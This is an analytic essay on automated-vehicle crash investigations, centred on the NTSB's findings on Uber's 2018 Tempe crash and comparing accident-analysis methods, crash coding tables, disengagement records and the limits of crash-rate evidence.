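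Poor safety culture is the broadest cause in the ranked statement and the hardest to test. The Board inferred it largely from missing structures and unenforced rules, then treated it as the source of Uber's other failures. The evidence is stronger for the failure to review video as a cause, because it left the phone ban almost unenforced. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. Uber expected a full safety management system to take four to five years.

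### Arizona's rules for testing

Arizona required less of companies that kept a person in the car. Under an order the governor signed on 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash, a company testing empty cars had to state in writing that the cars could reach a minimal risk condition and met some other basic requirements. The state had no process for checking the statement. Companies with an operator on board were exempt, so Uber submitted nothing. The rule was based on the assumption that the operator would supervise the car.

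Pennsylvania's permit process for testing automated vehicles was voluntary, but all six companies testing there had applied, and officials had asked each for more information before approving its application. For roads with speed limits above 25 mph, state guidance called for either a second operator or extra training for a lone operator. Under that guidance, Uber's tests on a 45 mph road in Tempe would have needed one or the other.

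The Board acknowledged that no comprehensive study had measured whether such state rules work. It therefore based its finding against Arizona on the reasoning that a review would probably have questioned Uber's plan. The Board also found that Arizona had suspended Uber but not changed its rules, so in November 2019 other companies could still test there as Uber had.

### Charges against the operator but not Uber

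The criminal case took a different course from the safety investigation. Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, speculated from the video that neither a human nor an automated driver could have avoided it. She still refused to rule out charges against the operator, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car's Fatal Crash Raises More Questions*. In late June 2018 the police blamed distracted driving in a report of about 300 pages, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

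In March 2019 the county attorney of Yavapai County, Sheila Polk, announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Her office had taken the case because the local prosecutor had a possible conflict of interest. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in August 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (FreightWaves, *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*).

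Polk decided not to charge Uber eight months before the Board adopted its findings on the company, so those findings could not have influenced her. Even if she had seen them, they might not have changed her decision. A prosecutor must prove that a particular defendant committed a defined offence. A poor safety culture is not an offence, and it is much easier to prove that a named person was watching television at the wheel.

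The two processes therefore addressed different questions, but both named the operator first. Press interpretations of the Board's report varied. ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* (2019) interpreted the report as assigning most of the blame to Uber. This interpretation fits the number of findings about Uber better than it fits the probable cause.

### Two methods on the same facts

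Other methods of accident analysis do not produce a probable cause. Stanton (2019) applied eight of them to the Tempe crash in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, written for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity. Two of them treat the operator's role very differently.

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) came from aviation. It builds on James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when weaknesses in several layers of defence line up. An analyst assigns each failure to a category at one of four levels, starting with the unsafe act and working back to the organisation.

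The engineer Nancy Leveson developed the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which treats safety as a problem of control. Investigators apply it to accidents using a method called Causal Analysis using Systems Theory (CAST). They map who or what controls each part of the system, then look for missing instructions, poor feedback and mistaken beliefs that made control inadequate.

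Stanton wrote before the final report was published, relying on press accounts and the preliminary findings, and got some facts wrong. Stanton described the street as unlit and suggested better lighting, but the NTSB later found that the streetlights sufficiently lit Herzberg's path. Another of the eight analyses treated a failure to detect the pedestrian as the central hazard, although the car's sensors had detected her. The methods were not at fault, but they could not correct errors in the evidence.

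An analyst who applied the HFACS categories to the Board's final facts could code them like this:

| HFACS level | Facts at Tempe | Possible category |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Operator streamed a programme against company rules and missed the pedestrian | Violation; skill-based error |
| Preconditions | She had become complacent; the car gave no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact | Adverse mental state; technical environment |
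| Unsafe supervision | Supervisors rarely reviewed video; managers assigned one operator per car | Inadequate supervision; planned inappropriate operations |
| Organisational influences | Uber had no safety plan and did not enforce its drug tests | Organisational process; organisational climate |

A CAST analysis of the same facts could produce this:

| Controller | What it failed to control | Why |
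|---|---|---|
| Driving software | The car's approach to the pedestrian | Wrong predictions; rules that withheld hard braking |
| Operator | The software's error | She was looking away and got no alert when the braking hold began |
| Supervisors | Phone use | They rarely looked at the feedback available on video |
| Uber's managers | The risk from known software limits | They had no adequate process for assessing it |
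| Arizona | The safety of tests on its roads | It required no application if an operator was on board |
| NHTSA | The safety of tests nationally | Its safety self-assessments were voluntary and needed no approval |

HFACS and CAST differ most in how they treat the software. In HFACS, its braking rules are part of the technical environment in which the operator made her mistake. CAST treats the software as a controller, so its failure needs an explanation whatever the operator was doing. A CAST analysis therefore includes the predictions and braking rules that the Board left out of its ranked statement.

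The methods also differ in how they treat government's role. The highest level in the original HFACS is the organisation, though later versions add outside influences. CAST includes state and federal regulators from the start.

HFACS and CAST also treat the operator's conduct differently. An analyst using HFACS must decide whether she made an error or broke a rule, and a violation can be routine or exceptional. A routine violation is habitual and tolerated, which would point towards her supervisors, but the Board's findings do not establish how she behaved on earlier trips. In CAST, the more important question is why the company did not learn that she was using her phone.

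CAST gives the better account of this crash, because the software, the operator and the company each relied on protection that another was not providing. But it takes more work. Three experts who rated the methods for Stanton judged CAST high in complexity and low in ease of use, and HFACS low in complexity and high in ease of use. They rated the evidence for HFACS's reliability as medium and gave CAST no rating for reliability. CAST also doesn't rank its results, so a company with six inadequate controls would need another way to decide which to fix first. Stanton recommended a third method, AcciMap, which links failures across levels from equipment to government.

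### Whether the operator absorbs the blame

*Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2026) reports Leveson's objection to lists of causes in general. Leveson argues that looking for causes in the form of events or errors tends to lead to blame, and that investigators should ask why the errors happened. Appicharla also warns of hindsight bias, which leads people who know the outcome to overestimate what others could have foreseen. This warning applies equally to judgements about Uber's managers and about the operator, although the managers' own training programme had anticipated jaywalking.

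In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the moral and legal responsibility when the system fails, even if that person had limited control. Holding that person responsible protects the technology's reputation, just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Much of the Tempe case fits that description. Uber relied on the operator to step in while its software withheld braking, but the software did not alert her in time. She was the only party to face a criminal charge. Bruce Landsberg, then the Board's vice chairman, noted in a concurring statement that Uber, too, had been complacent when it dropped the second operator because testing seemed to be going well.

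However, the operator did have a duty, and she had more control than Elish's term implies. She could brake or steer at any time, had a clear view of the road and knew that phones were forbidden. She was also watching a programme, which is different from the gradual loss of attention that affects even conscientious operators. The criticism is even weaker for Philadelphia, where the driver was drunk and speeding. It is stronger for San Antonio, where Ford's system treated the driver's repeated glances at a screen as adequate attention.

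Defenders of the Board can also point to its recommendations. After Tempe it issued two to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle administrators and one to Uber. In 2026 it issued six new ones, three to NHTSA, two to Ford and one to the US Department of Transportation. In none of the twelve did the Board ask drivers or operators to pay more attention. It therefore named a human as the cause without treating human behaviour as the main thing to fix.

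That only partly answers the objection that the ranking leads to the wrong remedy. The companies and agencies can decline the recommendations, as the transport department and NHTSA did with the crash-data recommendations after Williston. The public is also more likely to remember one sentence about a distracted operator than a list of requests to regulators.

The Board could reduce the problem without denying the operator's responsibility, because its format allows joint causes. At Williston it ranked two drivers' failures equally. A similar statement for Tempe could have named both the operator's failure to watch the road and Uber's decision to rely on one poorly supervised person to compensate for the known limits of its software.

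## Comparing investigations to find patterns

A probable cause ranks the failures in one accident, so it is a poor basis for comparing several. If an analyst counted only the first-named causes, human error would account for all five completed NTSB cases in the table below, although the automation also failed to respond properly to the hazard in at least four of them. To find patterns, an analyst has to go back to the findings and record every failure in each case under the same headings.

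### Coding the cases

Each accident gets one row, and the analyst fills in each column separately. A failure belongs in the table if it meets two conditions:

- A person, machine or organisation did not do a job that it had.
- The evidence suggests that the accident would otherwise have been less likely or less severe.

An accident with several failures gets several unranked entries. Column totals can therefore add up to more than the number of accidents, and they do not show how blame is divided.

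The table omits Uber's failure to drug-test its operator because the NTSB ruled out impairment. Waymo's decisions before the Austin incident of 12 January 2026 are harder to code. The company had refused the school district's request to stop driving at school-bus times, and Koopman notes that it could also have put safety drivers in its cars. Either step might well have prevented the incident, but no investigation has found that Waymo was wrong not to take one, so the entry under organisation is "not established".

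"Not established" means the evidence does not settle whether there was a failure. "None found" requires evidence that the person or system did the job. A dash means the role did not exist. Planning and routing errors are in the first column with perception errors.

| Accident | Perception stage, or later machine error | Monitoring | Authorisation | Fallback | Organisation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
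| Williston, 2016 | Detection: crossing lorry outside the design | Inattention, overreliance | – | Left to driver | Design allowed long inattention | Final |
| Las Vegas, 2017 | Not named as a cause | Attendant not in position to take control | – | Not named as a cause | Test design and approval listed as an issue | Final |
| Tempe, 2018 | Prediction; rules then withheld braking | Operator on phone | – | Left to operator | Weak risk assessment and supervision | Final |
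| San Francisco, 2023 | Impact and lane edge wrongly located | – | None sought before moving | Pulled over with a person underneath | Not established as a cause | Company reports, recall |
| San Antonio, 2024 | No response; stage not established | Distraction, overreliance | – | Left to driver | Brief glances reset the monitoring timer | Final |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Detection: too late, at lowest confidence | Alcohol, likely phone use | – | Left to driver | Speed control not tied to BlueCruise | Final |
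| Atlanta school bus, 2025 | Signals not visible, or wrong decision to clear the way | – | Not established | Not established | Not established | Recall, defect inquiry |
| US 101, 2025 | Routing error | – | Not established | Stopped in a live lane | Not established | Company report |
| Scottsdale, 2025 | Not established | – | Not established | Stayed on a trapped foot | Not established | Company report |
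| Austin school bus, 2026 | Not established | – | Agent answered "No" | Not established | Not established | Preliminary |
| Santa Monica, 2026 | Not established | – | None found | None found | Not established | Preliminary, defect inquiry |

The eleven cases are not all independent, since five involve Waymo and the two Ford crashes involve the same model. Adding the other Autopilot crashes would mostly repeat the Williston row and give one manufacturer's design more weight.

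All five final findings concern vehicles with a human on board, and none of the six driverless cases has a final finding from the NTSB. Comparing supervised with driverless vehicles therefore also means comparing final findings with provisional evidence.

### Hazards detected but not acted on

Tempe is the clearest case, because the log shows that radar detected Elaine Herzberg more than five seconds before impact. The Cruise crash in San Francisco is another, since the software briefly detected the pedestrian's legs under the car but did not use the information. Atlanta would be a third case if the explanation in Waymo's recall report is correct, but the company has also said that the bus's signals were not visible to the car.

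The Philadelphia and Williston crashes count against the pattern. In the Philadelphia crash, the log has no record of a stationary vehicle until it was too late to stop. In the Williston crash, Tesla had not designed its systems to identify a crossing lorry. The San Antonio crash cannot be counted for or against the pattern because there is no log.

The pattern therefore fits the automated driving systems better than the partial automation. Differences in recording may explain part of this, because an analyst can code a hazard as "detected" only if the car stored what it detected. Uber's car kept a full list of objects, while Ford's module stored only the vehicle it identified as directly ahead. As recording improves, this kind of failure may seem to become more common even if it happens no more often.

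### A human relied on where attention is weakest

The Williston, Tempe and San Antonio cases support this pattern, because each design depended on someone watching for a rare failure during a long period in which nothing went wrong. The Philadelphia case is weaker support, because a drunk, speeding driver would have been dangerous in any car. The Las Vegas and Austin cases involved problems other than inattention. The attendant in Las Vegas was in the wrong position to take control, and the remote agent in Austin had to answer a short question rather than monitor for a long time.

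The table cannot show how often supervision fails, because it includes only accidents. A supervisor who intervenes in time prevents the accident, so the table will nearly always show a human who did not act. Studies of ordinary driving are better evidence. The NTSB cites 2025 work by Reagan and colleagues, which found that drivers did considerably more secondary tasks with a later system that steered for longer without interruption than with an earlier system from the same manufacturer. If that holds generally, more capable partial automation makes its supervisors less reliable.

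### One layer weakened because another was assumed to work

To apply this label, an analyst needs evidence of what the designers were relying on, which a crash log does not contain. The Tempe crash qualifies because Uber's software withheld hard braking and left the operator to deal with the worst cases. The label does not fit the absence of Volvo's emergency braking, however, because Uber had technical reasons for switching it off.

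Ford's design also fits the pattern. At highway speeds like those in the two crashes, its cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle, and Ford relies on the driver to notice one. This rule may have decided the outcome in San Antonio, but probably not in Philadelphia. The NTSB identified another weakness of the same kind, which is that drivers can switch off automatic emergency braking while BlueCruise is driving. The table leaves this out because neither driver had done it.

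The Cruise crash does not fit this pattern, because the car pulled over without waiting for remote staff and so was not depending on them to catch a mistake. In Austin, Waymo's software may have relied on the remote agent's answer, and the agent may have relied on the software to reject a bad answer, but the NTSB has not yet said what information either had.

### Fallbacks tuned to the wrong kind of event

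In three cases, the vehicle's response did not suit the situation. In San Francisco, Cruise's car responded as if to a minor side impact. On US 101, a Waymo stopped on the freeway as it might on a city street. In Scottsdale, another Waymo stayed still when it needed to move a few inches. Santa Monica is a counterexample, because the car stayed still until a human had assessed the scene.

The supporting evidence comes almost entirely from the companies' own accounts. The failures also need opposite corrections, because the car in San Francisco should have stayed still and the one in Scottsdale should have moved.

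### Recurrence after a remedy

An analyst has to separate a repeated outcome from a repeated failure. Waymo's cars passed more stopped school buses in January 2026, after the December recall, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another case on 25 March, when children were boarding. But the recalled fault was a wrong decision inside the car, while the 12 January case involved a wrong answer from a remote agent, so the same failure may not have recurred.

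The Ford crashes are a looser example. Ford's cars had the kind of safeguards the NTSB had urged other manufacturers to adopt after the Williston crash, but two disengaged drivers still hit stationary vehicles. The weakness was now in the rules for interpreting the driver's gaze rather than in the use of steering-wheel torque to monitor attention.

The table contains no good counterexample to this pattern. After their crashes, Uber resumed testing only on a short, slow loop and Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet, so the absence of a repeat is weak evidence that the repairs worked.

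### What a review of 78 Waymo crashes adds

Larger datasets include ordinary crashes that no agency would investigate individually. For Understanding AI, one journalist read the reports that Waymo filed with NHTSA between 15 August 2025 and 16 March 2026, and selected 78 crashes of driverless cars that caused an injury or set off an airbag:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
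| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction | 12 |
| Another vehicle or a bicycle hit a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Nothing hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault mixed or unclear | 4 |

In 24 of the 48 rear-end crashes, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In 13 it was moving, and in six it was giving way. This is good evidence that other drivers' mistakes account for most of these crashes, but the categories describe how the vehicles collided, not why. A couple of the rear-end crashes may have followed needless braking. In one, the car had stopped because it detected "a potential nearby emergency vehicle", which may not have existed. If it didn't, a false detection helped cause a crash that was counted as another driver's error.

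The review has other limits. It relied largely on the company's own accounts, one person chose the categories, and it included only incidents with an injury or an airbag deployment, so it left out incidents like those involving the Austin school buses.

### Recent academic coding

The recent academic studies also classify crashes by type more often than by cause. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) collected 615 California crash reports from April 2018 to January 2024 and sorted 322 of them by what the vehicles were doing just before the collision.

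Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, came closer to examining cause in *Rise of the machines*. They started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered 977 incidents once duplicates were removed. They then excluded crashes on private property or under manual driving, events that were not crashes, and two incidents with unusable narratives, which left 736. For each one they recorded the crash type, whether the Level 4 vehicle was the main contributor, and whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police.

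They judged 159 of the 736 definitely or possibly worth reporting. The Level 4 vehicle was the likely main contributor in 23 of these, or 14%. That judgement concerns the vehicle as a whole and does not distinguish a perception failure from a bad fallback.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, instead of human readers to code 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026 into 11 crash types. For the years with comparable human data, Jang found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 0.19 to 0.56. These are shares of crashes, so we cannot tell from them whether driverless cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

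Jang also shows how a coding rule can create a false pattern. When any tow makes a crash count as serious, reversing crashes appear to make up about ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. The excess disappears when only a tow of the other vehicle counts. Fleet companies often tow an automated car that cannot resume driving by itself, even if it has little damage.

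### Agreement between coders

Teoh and colleagues treated a code as final when two of the three authors agreed on it, and discussed the remaining cases. Their account of the method gives no agreement statistic, so readers cannot tell how often the coders disagreed at first.

Percentage agreement would not be enough, because coders can often agree by chance when one answer dominates. The three researchers judged that the Level 4 vehicle was not the main contributor in 657 of the 736 crashes, or 89%. Two people who each answered "no" at random 89% of the time would agree on about 80% of cases. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If real coders agreed on 90% of these cases, kappa would be only about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

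Jang could test the model's accuracy because the federal form records some facts separately from the narrative. The model identified the crash type correctly in 74% of the 1,685 crashes that Jang could check. It correctly classified the automated car as striking or struck in 87% of 1,604 crashes. But among 26 crashes in which the recorded contact areas show that the automated car was the striking car, the model classified it that way in only 7. Jang attributes this to how operators word their narratives.

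Agreement between coders would not reveal such an error, because two people who read the same one-sided narrative can both be wrong. The narratives also omit information. The form listed a police agency for 512 crashes that Jang examined, and the model classified 240 of them as not worth reporting to the police. In 237 of those, the narrative did not mention the police.

Two analysts should fill in the accident table above independently from the same documents and report their agreement for each column. They would probably disagree most about the braking rules in the Tempe crash, which one might code as a planning error and the other as a failed fallback.

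### The California disengagement records

Disengagement reports record the moments when control passed from the software to a human, usually without a crash, so they seem to provide information that accident files lack. California requires companies testing automated vehicles to file them every year.

In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues analysed the reports from September 2014 to November 2016, which covered 144 vehicles, 1,116,605 miles, 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents. They used a program to match phrases in the reports to a dictionary of failures, and attributed 64% of the disengagements to the machine-learning systems for perception and control.

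That share depends heavily on interpretation. One Waymo entry reads "Disengage for a recklessly behaving road user", which attributes the problem to someone else, but Banerjee and colleagues put it under machine learning and design. They argue that the car's behaviour can confuse other drivers even when those drivers are legally at fault. In one crash, a Waymo prototype stopped before a right turn and then crept forward to see the traffic. The driver behind thought it was completing the turn, moved off and hit it.

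The overall figure of one accident for every 127 disengagements does not represent any one company's fleet, because it combines companies that differed in what they tested, how they reported it and how far they drove. Bosch reported 2,067 disengagements and no accidents, while Waymo reported 464 disengagements and 25 accidents, or about one accident for every 19 disengagements.

The quality of disengagement reports remained poor. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US transport department, describes earlier research covering 159,840 disengagements up to November 2018. The researchers discarded about 147,000 of them, from two companies, because the human-initiated ones all carried the same description, "operator takeover". Only 4% of the 2022 and 2023 reports that Khan and colleagues analysed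 gave distinct descriptions. Human drivers initiated 86% of the disengagements in those reports, some purely out of caution.

Khan and colleagues divided the disengagements with a known cause as follows:

| Category | Share |
|---|---|
| Prediction | 24% |
| Planning | 21% |
| System, such as hardware | 17% |
| Perception | 17% |
| Control | 11% |
| Localisation (the vehicle's estimate of its own position) | 9% |
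| Outside the driving system | 1% |

Perception accounts for 17% here, but the same data give 50% under the broader definition, which also covers prediction and the machine's estimate of its own position. Khan and colleagues also warn that these categories mostly describe what the system did inadequately and seldom identify the root cause. Since most reports repeated wording from other reports, a single misleading phrase could affect many entries.

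Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel (2024) tried to list possible causes before counting them. *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles* derived 15 classes from 588 crash records and tested them on 117 California reports. Because the original records clustered around a few causes, Saffary and colleagues added examples from news headlines and their own experience. The taxonomy is therefore more useful as a checklist for investigators than as evidence of how common each cause is.

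### Why investigated accidents cannot give failure rates

Agencies choose which accidents to investigate by severity and novelty, and surveys then reuse the same few cases. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, for example, illustrates automated-driving failures with Tempe, Tesla's Autopilot crashes and Cruise. Databases built from news reports have a similar bias. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examined 793 collision reports that companies had to file in California. Cruise filed between six and eight a month before its suspension in October 2023 and almost none afterwards. The AI Incident Database, which relies on media coverage, showed no such drop.

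A rate also needs a measure of exposure, which depends on the type of failure. Perception failures might be counted per mile driven or per hazard encountered, monitoring failures per hour of supervised driving, authorisation failures per question answered by remote staff, and fallback failures per fallback started. Companies publish almost none of these exposure figures, and the robotaxi developers refused to tell Senator Markey how often their cars send requests for help.

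Calculating a crash rate requires mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, and Teoh and colleagues used it to compare Waymo's 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles with crashes by human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. The estimate for one type of crash can still be imprecise if there are few crashes of that type. Waymo's rate of running into the vehicle ahead was 91% lower, but this estimate is based on two crashes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 63% to 98%. These figures don't measure the rate of perception, authorisation or fallback failures.

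The largest gap is in records of recoveries, because a failure that someone catches in time seldom leaves a public record as informative as the dive logs of the underwater vehicle Sentry. Suppose that in one year a fleet has 1,000 perception failures, of which supervisors catch all but 10 before they cause accidents, and 20 failed fallbacks, of which 10 injure someone. An investigator who sees only the accidents would find 10 of each and might conclude that the two problems are equally common, although perception failures were 50 times as frequent.
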